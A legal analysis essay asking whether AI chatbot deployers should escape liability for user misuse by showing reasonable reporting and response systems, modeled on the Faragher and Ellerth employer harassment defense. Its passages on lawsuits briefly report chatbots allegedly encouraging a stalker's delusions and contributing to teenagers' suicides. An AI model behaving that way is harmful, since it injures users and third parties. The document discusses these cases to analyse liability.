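# Should AI deployers escape misuse liability by showing reasonable reporting and response systems?

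## Liability for misuse and the defense proposed

Companies that offer AI systems to the public can be sued over how customers use those systems. If a customer uses a chatbot to harass or defraud someone, the victim may sue the customer, but the customer may be anonymous or have no money, and the company is usually easier to find and better able to pay. American courts have only begun to decide when such a company is liable. One proposal would excuse a company that gave people a reasonable way to report misuse and acted promptly on what it learned. The proposal is modeled on employment law. In Faragher and Ellerth, both decided in 1998, the Supreme Court gave employers a defense of this kind against claims of harassment by a supervisor.

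### The parties, and what counts as misuse

In a hypothetical case, a man called Mark opens an account with a chatbot service after a breakup. He has the chatbot write hundreds of messages in the voices of different strangers, which he sends to his former partner, Anna. He also has it write an official-looking report that describes her as mentally unstable, which he sends to her employer.

Mark is the user and Anna is the victim. The deployer is the company that runs the chatbot service and can monitor, restrict or end people's use of it. The developer is the company that trained the underlying model. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, while a small firm that builds its service on another company's model is only a deployer. Mark accepted the deployer's terms of use when he signed up. Anna has no dealings with the deployer, and she may not know which chatbot Mark used, or that he used one at all.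 In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) noted that a person faces the same difficulty when a criminal uses an AI system to help steal their bank login.

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports a real case similar to the example. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had helped her former boyfriend produce false clinical-style reports about her, which he sent to her family, colleagues and clients.

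Misuse means a user's deliberate use of an AI system to harm someone. In a malfunction, the system does harm that its user never intended. Van der Merwe and his co-authors give the example of a criminal who uses a model to write a destructive computer worm as misuse, and that of a model that hacks into bank accounts after a user tells it to make money as malfunction. One lawsuit can involve both. The woman in California is suing over what her former boyfriend did with ChatGPT and also over how the system behaved, since she alleges that it encouraged his delusions. Companies sometimes use the word "misuse" more loosely. Lawler (2025), in *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT*, reported on a suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after months of talking to ChatGPT. OpenAI blamed his own "misuse" of the product, although the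 case has no separate victim whom a user set out to hurt.

### What the victim has to prove

Anna's claim would fall under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which in the United States is mostly state law made by judges. How hard her case is to win depends on which liability rule the court applies.

Vicarious liability makes one party liable for another's wrong because of the relationship between them. A delivery firm pays for the damage when its driver runs a red light on the job, even if it chose and trained the driver with great care. The injured person must prove that the driver did wrong, was employed by the firm, and was acting within the job, but need not prove that the firm was at fault. Anna would struggle here because Mark is a customer who does no work for the deployer, and a business is not ordinarily vicariously liable for its customers.

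Under negligence law, the deployer is liable for its own carelessness. Anna has to prove four things: that the deployer owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused her harm, and that the harm is of a kind the law compensates. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) explains that courts decide what care was reasonable by looking at the foreseeable risks, the gravity of the possible harm and the burden of better safeguards. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, a company that falls short of its industry's safety standards gives the plaintiff strong evidence of negligence, but a company that meets every regulation can still lose, because courts usually treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient. They also note that the general duty of care protects people against injury to their bodies and property, while duties concerning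 emotional and reputational harm are narrower. Much of the harm Mark did to Anna is emotional and reputational.

Under strict liability, defendants must pay for harm they caused even if they took reasonable care. One branch covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town, and courts seldom add to the list. Product liability is more likely to matter for AI. Anna would have to prove that the chatbot was a product, that it was defective, and that the defect caused her harm. In principle she would not have to prove that the company was careless, but the rules differ from state to state, and many states consider reasonableness when they define a defect.

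Until recently, it was unclear whether software counted as a product. In May 2025, in Garcia v. Character Technologies, a federal court in Florida allowed a mother whose 14-year-old had died by suicide to proceed with product claims over a companion chatbot, but only over defects in the app, not the ideas it expressed. *Emerging AI Legal Risks* (2026), a survey by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, quotes the allegations the court relied on, including that the app "omits reporting mechanisms." A missing complaint channel can therefore already help a plaintiff as part of an alleged defect. The European Union has gone further by legislation, with a revised Product Liability Directive that extends no-fault liability to software, including AI systems, for products placed on the market from December 2026.

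### Answering for someone else's deliberate wrong

Mark chose to harass Anna, and courts hesitate to hold anyone else liable for such a choice. They often reason that a deliberate crime breaks the causal chain between the defendant's conduct and the harm. They also worry about where liability would stop, since almost every crime involves goods or services that somebody supplied.

Both concerns shaped a ruling by New York's highest court on November 23, 2026. Survivors and relatives of the people killed in a racist shooting at a Buffalo supermarket in 2022 had sued Meta, Alphabet, Reddit and other companies, alleging that addictive platforms had helped radicalize the gunman. The court dismissed the claims by four votes to three (Peltz, 2026, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*). In dismissing the claims against Meta, Alphabet and Reddit, the majority held in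 a short unsigned opinion that the gunman's acts were so extraordinary that they severed the causal chain. Judge Halligan, whose vote decided the case, wrote separately that the gunman had planned the attack at length and that liability based on a correlation between social media use and crime would "sweep broadly, to say the least."

*NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* (Goldman, 2026) notes that a footnote limits the ruling to unusual facts, in which the platforms' features allegedly harmed the gunman and not the plaintiffs directly. Users who sue over harm to themselves have had more success. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent toward a young woman who had used their platforms since childhood, and awarded $6 million. Anna's case falls between these two kinds of case. She never used the chatbot, but its own words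 reached and harmed her, whereas the Buffalo plaintiffs blamed the platforms for their effect on the gunman's mind.

This reluctance also has limits. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the modern trend is to relieve a defendant of liability for a third party's misuse only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. AI companies publicly warn about misuse of their own systems, which makes it harder for them to call it unforeseeable. But courts can read foreseeability broadly or narrowly, and some have protected gun manufacturers even from claims over plainly foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such liability socially undesirable. States may well reach different answers for AI. OpenAI is making arguments of this type in Florida. It has told a federal court that it could not have known what the gunman in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University was planning and had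 no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Courts make a well-established exception when the defendant has a "special relationship" with the wrongdoer or the victim. A parent may have to restrain a violent child, and an innkeeper may have to protect guests from intruders. In some states, a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person must take steps to protect that person.

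Another exception covers defendants whose own conduct added to the danger. Someone who lends a car to a visibly drunk driver is negligent for lending it, even though someone else did the driving. A federal judge in California applied similar reasoning to AI in March 2026, in Bouck v. Meta. Investors who lost money to a penny-stock fraud advertised on Facebook and Instagram alleged that Meta's generative AI tools had written parts of the advertisements. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) quotes the judge's view that Meta allegedly "did more than just sit idle," so the investors did not need to plead a special relationship. The precedent helps Anna but is weak, since the judge was deciding only whether the complaint could go forward.

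Legislatures can also create liability directly. Under a Minnesota law that took effect in August 2026, a technology provider can owe up to $500,000 if someone uses its system to make a fake nude image of a real person, according to MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026). MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reported that a federal judge has let the state enforce the law while xAI, an AI company, challenges it.

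### Section 230 and AI-generated output

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If Mark had written his messages himself and posted them on a social network, the network would ordinarily be protected. A chatbot company would have more difficulty using Section 230 to avoid the questions above, because its chatbot composed the messages.

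Courts have not settled whether Section 230 protects text that a company's own system generates, but recent rulings lean against it. In Bouck, the judge refused to apply Section 230 at the pleading stage, reasoning that the fraudsters had supplied the idea but Meta had created the language that the AI tools added. On the same day he dismissed a companion case, Suddeth v. Meta, in which the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the fraudsters' advertisements. Bouck ended in June 2026, when the judge held that federal securities law barred the investors' state-law claims, so no higher court will review his reasoning on AI unless the investors appeal. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (Crowell & Moring, August 2026), a law firm's overview, contrasts these rulings with a 2024 decision that let a platform keep its protection when it used AI only to moderate users' posts.

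Character.AI did not raise Section 230 as a defense in the Garcia case, as Fortune (2025) reported, but OpenAI did raise it against the Raine family. Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote the section, thinks it does not cover a chatbot's output, according to Reason.

A further ruling weakens Section 230's protection even where it applies. On August 10, 2026, in lawsuits over young people's use of social media, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) that the section gives a defense to liability, not immunity from being sued. A company that fails to get a case dismissed on this ground therefore has no right to appeal immediately and may first have to go through evidence gathering and a trial. Anyone drafting a new defense for AI deployers faces the same choice between ending a case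 at the outset and offering a ground for winning it later.

### What the proposed defense contains

In its basic form, the defense requires the deployer to have had a channel through which a victim or witness could report the misuse. The deployer must also show either that it did not know of the misuse and had no reason to know, or that it responded promptly and adequately once it found out, for instance by closing Mark's account and keeping him from opening another. The employer version also requires the defendant to show that the victim unreasonably failed to complain. Under that version, Anna could lose because she never wrote to a company whose name she did not know.

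People who favor "a defense" may have quite different things in mind, because the same elements can carry different legal weight.

| Strength of the defense | What happens to Anna's claim if the deployer proves the elements |
|---|---|
| Complete bar | The claim fails, even if the deployer was careless in some other way |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court presumes that the deployer took reasonable care, and Anna can still win by proving that it did not |
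| Limit on damages | Anna can win but recovers less, for example nothing for harm that an early complaint would have prevented |
| Evidence of care | The jury weighs the reporting system together with everything else the deployer did or failed to do |

State bills have already included some of these forms. California's SB 813 proposed a liability shield for AI developers who comply with outside safety standards, according to AI Frontiers. A Rhode Island bill described in the same commentary would create a presumption that favors the victim. A court would presume that an AI system had whatever state of mind the tort requires, unless the company proved otherwise.

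The weakest form in the table is roughly current negligence law. If Anna sues a deployer for negligence, the company can already show the jury its reporting page, its response times and the date it closed Mark's account. If the jury finds that the company took reasonable care overall, the company wins without a special defense. Under a complete bar, evidence of good reporting and response would be enough to end the case. Anna would then lose some cases she could win today, mainly those where the company handled complaints well but was careless about something else, such as releasing the chatbot without testing whether it would help a stalker.

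Deployers would have other reasons to want the bar. It could make their liability easier to predict and might spare them some trials, and the chance to qualify for it could persuade them to build better complaint channels. How many trials it would spare them is uncertain, because juries often decide whether a response was "reasonable" or "prompt." An affirmative defense also puts the burden of proof on the deployer, which holds the account records and complaint logs. In an ordinary negligence case, Anna must prove carelessness from outside the company.

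The comparison with employers depends on who is liable by default. An employer whose supervisor harasses a subordinate is vicariously liable by default, without the employee having to prove that the company was at fault, and the defense lets employers who took care avoid that liability. A deployer facing a negligence claim is not liable unless the victim proves fault. If legislators gave deployers the same defense without changing that rule, they would be protecting them from a liability without fault that they did not face. The parallel is closer under strict product liability or a statute like Minnesota's, where a company may have to pay however careful it was. A defense based on good reporting and response would then take into account care that might otherwise make no difference.

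## How the employer defense to harassment claims works

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate in the "terms, conditions, or privileges of employment" because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The statute does not mention harassment, but in 1971 a federal appeals court held that a working environment full of racial hostility could itself be a form of discrimination. The Supreme Court agreed in 1986, in Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson. An employee who sues has to prove that the harassment was severe or pervasive enough to change the conditions of her work, so occasional teasing or an offhand remark is not enough.

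The Court said much less in Meritor about when an employer is liable for harassment by its staff. It told judges to look to agency law, the rules on when one party is liable for the acts of someone who works for it, and said employers are not automatically liable for harassment by supervisors. Over the next decade, appeals courts held employers vicariously liable when a supervisor demanded sexual favors in exchange for a job benefit, which gave plaintiffs a reason to describe their cases that way. Judges came to disagree about how to treat threats that a supervisor never carried out. The Supreme Court addressed the confusion in two cases decided on June 26, 1998, each by seven votes to two.

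### The two cases

Beth Ann Faragher worked part time and during summers as an ocean lifeguard for the city of Boca Raton, Florida, between 1985 and 1990, while she was in college. Only four to six of the 40 to 50 lifeguards were women. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* (1998), the trial judge found that Bill Terry, who ran the lifeguard section, repeatedly touched the women without invitation, and that David Silverman, a lieutenant and later captain, constantly made vulgar remarks. Faragher also alleged that Silverman told her, "Date me or clean the toilets for a year."

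Boca Raton adopted a sexual harassment policy in February 1986 but did not distribute it to the lifeguards' section, and Terry, Silverman and many lifeguards did not know it existed. Faragher never complained to senior management. She and other women talked to a third supervisor, Robert Gordon, but he thought it was not his place to pass their complaints on and told one of them that the city did not care. In April 1990 a former lifeguard, Nancy Ewanchew, wrote to the city's personnel director. The city investigated, found that Terry and Silverman had behaved improperly, reprimanded them, and made them choose between an unpaid suspension and the loss of annual leave. Faragher resigned two months after the letter and sued in 1992.

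She asked for nominal damages and her legal costs, and the trial judge awarded her one dollar. An appeals court reversed by seven votes to five, holding that the city was not responsible for what the two men had done. The Supreme Court then reversed the appeals court. It did not send the case back for the city to try to prove the new defense, because it held that the city had no serious prospect of doing so. The following February, the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit reinstated the trial judge's decision in a one-sentence order, *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* (1999).

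The city's policy failed to protect it from liability for three reasons. The city had not told the beach staff about the policy. Its officials had not tried to keep track of how supervisors like Terry and Silverman behaved. And the policy did not assure employees that they could bypass a harassing supervisor to complain, which mattered because the lifeguards at the beach station had almost no contact with anyone above Terry. The Court accepted that a small employer might take sufficient care informally, but said that a city with many departments in scattered places could not expect to prevent harassment without communicating a formal policy and a sensible complaint procedure.

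The other plaintiff, Kimberly Ellerth, knew about her employer's harassment policy. She sold fabrics in Chicago for Burlington Industries, which had more than 22,000 employees, and said that Ted Slowik, a vice president based in New York, had harassed her throughout her 14 months there. In *Burlington Industries, Inc. v. Ellerth* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court took her account as true because there had not yet been a trial. On a business trip, Slowik told her that he could make her life "very hard or very easy at Burlington." When she was being considered for a promotion, he expressed doubts because she was not "loose enough," and rubbed her knee. She got the promotion anyway. She chose not to tell her immediate supervisor about Slowik because the supervisor would have had a duty to report it, and she told the company why she had quit only about three weeks after leaving.

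A trial judge dismissed Ellerth's case, finding that Burlington neither knew nor should have known of the harassment. The appeals court reversed the dismissal, but its judges wrote eight separate opinions and did not agree on the reasoning. The Supreme Court held that Burlington was vicariously liable by default, but sent the case back to give it a chance to prove the defense, because it had a policy that Ellerth had not used. The Court did not decide whether her silence had been unreasonable.

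### Why employers answer for supervisors

Employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit within the scope of employment, including deliberate ones. If a salesperson lies to a customer to make a sale, the employer is liable even if it forbids lying, because the lie benefits the employer. A supervisor who harasses a subordinate is usually serving only himself, so in Ellerth the Court treated harassment by supervisors as generally outside the scope of employment. Under that rule alone, victims could have sued employers only for negligence.

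The Court found a basis for wider liability in the Restatement (Second) of Agency, a 1957 summary of agency law that judges often consult. Under one of its exceptions, an employer is liable for an act outside the scope of employment if the employee "was aided in accomplishing the tort by the existence of the agency relation." Read broadly, this exception would make employers vicariously liable even for harassment between coworkers, because any job gives a harasser regular contact with potential victims. No appeals court had accepted that, so the justices looked for something more than workplace contact.

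The U.S. Supreme Court based employers' liability for harassment by supervisors on the power that employers give supervisors. As the Court observed in Faragher, an employee can walk away from an offensive coworker or tell him off, but she takes a risk if she does the same to someone who can fire her or set her pay. That power makes a supervisor's insult more threatening even if the supervisor never mentions it. Employers also have more opportunity to screen, train and monitor supervisors than ordinary staff.

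Applied fully, this reasoning would make an employer liable for all harassment by supervisors, which the U.S. Supreme Court had ruled out in Meritor. The Court considered two ways to limit that liability. It rejected the first, requiring proof that the supervisor had openly invoked his authority, because open and implied threats are hard to tell apart. Similar cases would come out differently, and the parties would be tempted to litigate every one. The justices chose instead to leave liability in place and let the employer escape it by proving a defense. An employer that can reduce its liability by setting up a complaint procedure has a reason to do so, and an employee who complains early may stop the harassment before it becomes severe. The justices also drew on the tort doctrine of avoidable consequences, under which a victim cannot recover for harm that she could reasonably have avoided.

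Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Scalia, dissented in both cases. They would have held employers liable for a hostile environment only if the employee proved negligence, whoever the harasser was.

The legal basis for the 1998 rule has since weakened. In 2005 the American Law Institute, the body of lawyers and judges that writes the Restatements, published a third Restatement of agency law that dropped the exception for employees whose position had helped them commit the wrong. The Institute explained that a fuller treatment of apparent authority, together with the employer's own duty of reasonable care, would serve the same purposes. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Vance v. Ball State University* (2013) noted the change in a footnote but left the 1998 decisions alone because neither side had argued that the change undermined them. The rule remains secure under Title VII, but a court asked to extend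 it to businesses outside the employment context would find less support in general agency law than the justices did in 1998.

### The steps of the defense

The employee must first prove that a supervisor harassed her and that the harassment was serious enough to violate Title VII. The employer is then liable by default.

The court then considers whether the harassment ended in a "tangible employment action," meaning a significant change in her employment status, such as dismissal, demotion, a refused promotion or a serious loss of benefits. If it did, the employer has no defense. Under Ellerth, such an action is an act of the company itself. A coworker can injure someone as easily as a supervisor can, but only someone acting with the company's authority can dock her pay, and such a decision usually leaves a record that more senior managers can review. Slowik's threats did not count because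 he never carried them out.

If there was no such action, the employer may raise the defense and must prove it by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that each part is more likely true than not. It must prove both of the following:

1. It exercised reasonable care "to prevent and correct promptly any sexually harassing behavior."
2. The employee unreasonably failed to use the preventive or corrective opportunities that the employer provided, or to avoid harm in some other way.

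An employer can prove reasonable care without a written policy that includes a complaint procedure, though a court may consider whether the employer needed one. The employer can normally prove the other part of the defense by showing that the employee unreasonably failed to use the procedure. Courts have since decided which complaint policies are good enough and which reasons for not complaining are reasonable. Although both 1998 cases concerned sexual harassment, several appeals courts have applied the same rules to racial and other harassment under Title VII.

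The word "prevent" is important for any version of the defense written for AI companies, because an employer cannot satisfy the test just by receiving complaints and acting on them. Boca Raton investigated and disciplined both men once Ewanchew's letter reached the personnel director, but it still lost, partly because its officials had not been watching how supervisors behaved in the years before she wrote. A defense that depended only on reporting and response would omit the prevention requirement. Under the employers' test, a court would also examine what the deployer had done before Anna complained, for instance whether it had looked for accounts that produced hundreds of threatening messages.

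A defense based on reporting and response would be easier for the company in another way. An employer has to prove both parts of its defense, so on the Court's wording it cannot use the defense against an employee who complained promptly through the proper procedure. The employer remains liable for the harassment she had already suffered, however well it then responds. The basic form of the proposed AI defense would excuse a deployer in the same situation, because the deployer responded well to a prompt report.

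### Coworkers, and who counts as a supervisor

When a coworker is the harasser, the employer is liable only for its own negligence. The employee must prove that the company knew or reasonably should have known of the harassment and failed to take proper steps to stop it. If the employee cannot prove this, the claim fails and the employer needs no affirmative defense. Federal courts are divided on employer liability for harassment by customers.

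An employer's liability therefore depends heavily on whether the harasser was a supervisor, a term the Court did not define in 1998. The next year, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, defined it to include anyone who could take tangible employment actions or direct a subordinate's daily work, according to Sherman (2021). Some appeals courts largely followed the EEOC, while others required the power to hire, fire, demote, promote, transfer or discipline the victim.

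The Court settled the disagreement in Vance. Maetta Vance, a Black catering assistant at Ball State University, complained that a white catering specialist, Saundra Davis, had glared at her, slammed pots and pans around her and blocked her way on an elevator. The parties disputed how much of Vance's work Davis directed but agreed that Davis could not fire, demote or discipline her. The Court held, five to four, that a supervisor is someone the employer has empowered to take tangible employment actions against the victim. Davis therefore counted as a coworker, and Vance had to prove that the university was negligent. She could not, because the lower courts had found that the university responded reasonably to the incidents it knew about.

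Justice Alito's majority opinion relied heavily on predictability. A judge can often determine before trial whether someone had the power to fire or demote, whereas the EEOC's definition might force a jury to learn two sets of rules and decide which applied. Employees harassed by a coworker with some authority over their work could still sue their employer for negligence, and the jury should consider how much authority the coworker had. Justice Ginsburg, writing for the four dissenters, objected that people who control daily schedules and assignments can use that control to harass, even if they can't fire anyone.

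The facts of Faragher give some support to her objection. Silverman assigned the lifeguards their daily work and supervised their training, but according to the findings, Terry had the power to hire, subject to his superiors' approval. The city had never disputed that Silverman was a supervisor. After Vance, a lifeguard harassed by someone in Silverman's position might have to prove that the city was negligent. Employers could also try to limit their liability by reserving the power to fire for a few senior managers. The majority answered that those managers would have to rely on other people's recommendations, and that a court might then treat the people making them as holding the power in practice.

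| Who harassed | Basis of the employer's liability | Who proves what |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor, with a tangible employment action | Vicarious liability, with no defense | The employee proves the harassment and the action that resulted from it |
| Supervisor, without a tangible employment action | Vicarious liability, subject to the employer defense | The employee proves the harassment; the employer proves its own reasonable care and the employee's unreasonable failure to use the means provided |
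| Coworker | Negligence | The employee proves the harassment, and that the employer knew or should have known of it and failed to respond reasonably |

The burden of proof, shown in the last column, can decide a case when the evidence is thin. Suppose nobody can establish whether managers would have discovered the harassment if they had paid more attention. If the harasser was a coworker, the employee loses on that point because she had to prove it. If he was a supervisor, the gap counts against the employer, which has to prove that it took reasonable care.

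### The EEOC's withdrawn guidance

In 2024 the EEOC replaced its 1999 document and several others with a single guidance on workplace harassment, which set out these rules and described what an effective complaint process should contain. A federal judge in Texas struck down the parts about transgender employees in May 2025, and the commission rescinded the whole document on January 22, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *EEOC Vote Revokes Guidance Shielding Transgender Employees* (2026). The vote was two to one. Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat left on the commission, argued that her colleagues should have removed only the passages they disagreed with and objected that they had not asked for public comment, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

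The defense itself did not change, because it comes from Supreme Court decisions. The EEOC's guidance never bound the courts, so the justices were free to reject the agency's definition of a supervisor in Vance. The EEOC said when it announced the vote that the precedents "remain firmly in place," but employers have lost the agency's most detailed account of how to satisfy them. If lawmakers created a similar defense for AI deployers and left an agency to explain what "reasonable" meant, deployers could lose that explanation whenever control of the agency changed.

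### How some states depart from the federal rule

States have their own discrimination laws, and employees often sue under both state and federal law. Some states follow the federal model with changes. For example, New Jersey's highest court adopted the employer defense for the state's law in 2015, in Aguas v. State, but chose the EEOC's definition of a supervisor, which is broader than the one in Vance.

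California does not allow the defense to defeat a claim. Its Fair Employment and Housing Act applies a negligence standard to harassment by coworkers, but in State Department of Health Services v. Superior Court (2003), the California Supreme Court concluded that the Act makes employers strictly liable for harassment by supervisors. The court did allow employers to reduce the damages under the doctrine of avoidable consequences. To do so, an employer must prove that it took reasonable steps to prevent and correct harassment, that the employee unreasonably failed to use the measures it provided, and that using them would have prevented at least some of the harm.

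The federal test has no exact counterpart to that last requirement. A California employer must link the employee's silence to particular harm, and it is still liable for any harm that a timely complaint would not have prevented. The federal defense can defeat the whole claim, including for harm that occurred before any reasonable person would have complained.

In 2019, New York amended its Human Rights Law so that an employee's failure to complain to her employer no longer determines whether the employer is liable, although a court may still consider it. The amendment also removed the requirement that harassment be severe or pervasive, and gave employers a defense if the conduct amounted to no more than petty slights or trivial inconveniences. New York City's law is even stricter toward employers. In Zakrzewska v. New School (2010), the state's highest court held that the federal defense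 does not apply to claims under the city's law. Under that law, good anti-discrimination procedures can reduce civil penalties and punitive damages but do not remove an employer's liability for harassment by a supervisor.

Federal, California and New York State law can treat the same case differently. For example, a supervisor might harass an employee for a year without firing or demoting her. Her employer has taken reasonable care and has a sound complaint procedure. She knows about the procedure and has no good reason to avoid it, but she never complains. A complaint after two months would have ended the harassment. Under federal law, she can lose her entire claim. In California, she recovers for the harm of the first two months and for any later harm that a complaint would not have prevented. Under New York State law, the employer can cite her failure to complain, but that alone is not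 enough for it to win.

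## Whether a user resembles a supervisor, a coworker or a customer

Employers are liable for supervisors' misconduct because they gave the supervisors power over the victim. Mark's chatbot account gave him no such power over Anna. He can't cut her pay or change her hours, and she doesn't depend on his goodwill for anything she needs from the deployer. She can ignore his messages without risking her job, unlike an employee who ignores her boss.

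The account also let Mark send far more messages than he could have written himself, and because each seemed to come from a different stranger, Anna could not protect herself by blocking one sender. Her lawyer might argue that the service "aided" Mark, using the word from the Restatement on which the Supreme Court relied in Ellerth. But the Restatement refers to people aided by an agency relation, in which one person acts on another's behalf and under that person's control, and Mark was not acting for the deployer. Some users, such as a landlord who has a chatbot write threats to his tenants, do have authority over the people they harm, but they did not get it from the deployer.

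### What deployers can do about their users

The main reason for the supervisor rule is the supervisor's power over the victim, but an employer also chooses, directs and watches its staff, profits from their work and can dismiss them. A deployer's relationship with its users is similar in some of these ways.

| | Supervisor or coworker | Customer in a shop | User of a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | The employer hires him | He walks in | He signs up, usually with few checks |
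| Control | The employer directs his work | The shop sets rules for its premises | The deployer sets terms of use and can limit what the chatbot writes |
| Observation | The employer sees much of what he does at work | Staff see what happens in the shop | The deployer can record each request and answer, but not what he does with the text |
| Profit | The employer benefits from his work | He buys goods | He pays a fee or adds to the service's audience |
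| Exclusion | The employer can dismiss him | The shop can ban him | The deployer can close his account, but he may open another or switch services |

Users are most like customers in how they arrive and what they pay. But a deployer can prevent harm better than a shopkeeper, who cannot stop a customer from insulting a cashier and hears the insult no sooner than the cashier does. A chatbot can refuse to write a threat, and the deployer's systems process the words before Anna reads them. Although these abilities do not make Mark part of the deployer's staff, they would be relevant to how much care a jury expects in a negligence case.

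A business may be tempted to tolerate a harasser to protect its profits, but a chatbot company loses little by expelling one subscriber. It is tempted instead to save money on reviewing accounts, or to avoid strict filters that would annoy its other customers.

### Harassment by customers and other outsiders

Employment law already has rules for harassers who are not employees. An EEOC rule, 29 CFR 1604.11(e), makes an employer liable if it knew or should have known of an outsider's harassment and failed to take "immediate and appropriate corrective action." This is essentially the standard for harassment by coworkers. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question apply some form of this standard, but the Sixth Circuit refused to in *Bivens v. Zep, Inc.* (2025).

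In *Dunn v. Washington County Hospital* (2005), the Seventh Circuit explained why an employer can be liable for the conduct of someone it does not employ. Lisa Dunn, a nurse at the Illinois hospital, alleged that Thomas Coy, the doctor who headed obstetric and emergency services, made life miserable for her and other women there. Coy was an independent contractor, and the trial judge dismissed her discrimination claim because the hospital could not control him.

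Judge Easterbrook, writing for the appeals court, revived the claim. He reasoned that the hospital would be liable for its own failure to protect its staff, so it did not matter whether Coy was an employee, a contractor or a customer. He gave the example of a patient whose macaw bit and scratched women but not men. The macaw would not be an employee and would not respond to reasoning or sanctions, but the hospital could remove it, and would be responsible for exposing its female staff to the bird if it did nothing. Easterbrook added that, unless the harasser is a supervisor, the employee has to prove that the employer knew of the problem and did not act reasonably.

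The example seems to help Anna, because a deployer can remove Mark. But the hospital had a duty under Title VII to give Dunn a workplace free of discrimination, and the deployer has no comparable duty to Anna, who is neither its employee nor its customer. She is more like a passerby whom the macaw bites in the street. Ordinary tort law would decide the passerby's claim, and Easterbrook noted that it contains a similar principle, quoting a Restatement passage on people who negligently permit others to commit torts "upon premises or with instrumentalities under his control." A chatbot service could count as such an instrumentality. But Easterbrook's remark was an aside in an employment case, and Anna would still have to persuade a court that the deployer owed her a duty of care.

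A business may also know about an outsider's misconduct for years and do little. In the Fourth Circuit case *Freeman v. Dal-Tile Corporation* (2014), Lori Freeman, who is Black, worked at a stone yard in North Carolina and dealt almost daily with Timothy Koester, a customer's sales representative. By her account, he made sexual and racist remarks for three years. Her supervisor witnessed some of this, heard her complaints about more, and once scoffed in response. When Freeman went to human resources in 2009, a manager promised to ban Koester permanently, but the company then lifted the ban and told him only not to communicate with Freeman.

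The court adopted the negligence standard for outsiders and held that a jury could find Dal-Tile liable. It accepted that the ban on communication might have been enough if it had come sooner. In a partial dissent, Judge Niemeyer applied the same standard but disagreed about when the company's duty to act arose. He thought Koester's conduct became serious enough to be unlawful only in the summer of 2009, and that the company then intervened effectively.

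Dorothy Bivens, a sales representative for a cleaning products company in Detroit, visited a motel whose manager locked his office door behind her and asked her for a date. She refused, asked to leave, and told her supervisor, who gave the client to another sales team. The company later eliminated her job to cut costs. The Sixth Circuit rejected her harassment claim because the motel manager was not the company's agent. The judges reasoned that Title VII requires intentional discrimination, and that negligence in coworker cases is only a way to attribute an agent's intent to the employer. Since a customer is not an agent, they concluded, the employer is liable only if it wanted the harassment or was "substantially certain" that it would happen.

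The court acknowledged that it was "standing nearly alone." It counted six other appeals courts that apply a negligence theory to customers, but omitted the Fourth Circuit's decision in Freeman. It also claimed Dunn as support, because Easterbrook had asked whether the hospital "intentionally created or tolerated" unequal conditions. The judges in Freeman, however, had cited Dunn as a negligence case. Dunn has language that supports both readings, and the choice between them hardly mattered in that case because the hospital had allegedly known about Coy and done nothing. The Supreme Court declined to review Bivens in April 2026, HR Dive reported, so the disagreement remains.

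Cargill, a law student, points out in *The Sixth Circuit Made It Harder to Hold Employers Liable* that Bivens would have lost under the negligence standard too, because her supervisor acted as soon as he heard. The standard would matter in Cargill's example of a cashier who reports a customer's lewd comments. Her manager tells her not to worry because the customer may not return, and the next week the customer does it again. The manager knew and did nothing, but could hardly have been substantially certain that the customer would come back to the same cashier. Cargill also objects to the court's premise that businesses do not control their customers, since a business can refuse entry, eject people and set rules for dealing with staff. AI deployers have versions of all these powers over their users.

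Bivens gives deployers a good argument that they are not vicariously liable for users. The court described the company as merely a supplier to the motel, and a deployer is likewise a supplier to Mark. The intent requirement is less useful to deployers because the court derived it from Title VII. A victim suing for negligence under state tort law need not prove that the defendant intended the harm.

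### Why the defense could discount liability twice

If Mark is a customer, the analysis usually starts with negligence, and the employer defense was not designed for negligence claims. An employer tried to use the defense against a negligence claim in the Ninth Circuit case *Swinton v. Potomac Corporation* (2001). Troy Swinton was the only African American among about 140 employees at a company in Washington State. Jon Fosdick, a supervisor in another department, regularly told racist jokes in front of him. Swinton's own supervisor, Pat Stewart, heard them and laughed. A jury awarded Swinton $5,612 in back pay, $30,000 for emotional distress and $1 million in punitive damages.

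The company appealed, arguing that the trial judge should have told the jury about the employer defense when explaining the negligence claim. Without that instruction, it said, an employer would absurdly be better off when the harasser was the victim's own supervisor. The Ninth Circuit disagreed because the negligence claim already included the defense's central principle, that an employer can avoid liability by acting promptly to stop harassment. To win, Swinton had to prove that the company had not responded properly. The judges thought the "chief difference" between the defense and the claim was who bears the burden of proof.

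They also quoted an earlier ruling that an employee can prove negligence by showing that the employer "provided no reasonable avenue for complaint." The negligence inquiry for coworkers therefore already covers complaint channels and responses, the two things the proposed AI defense would reward.

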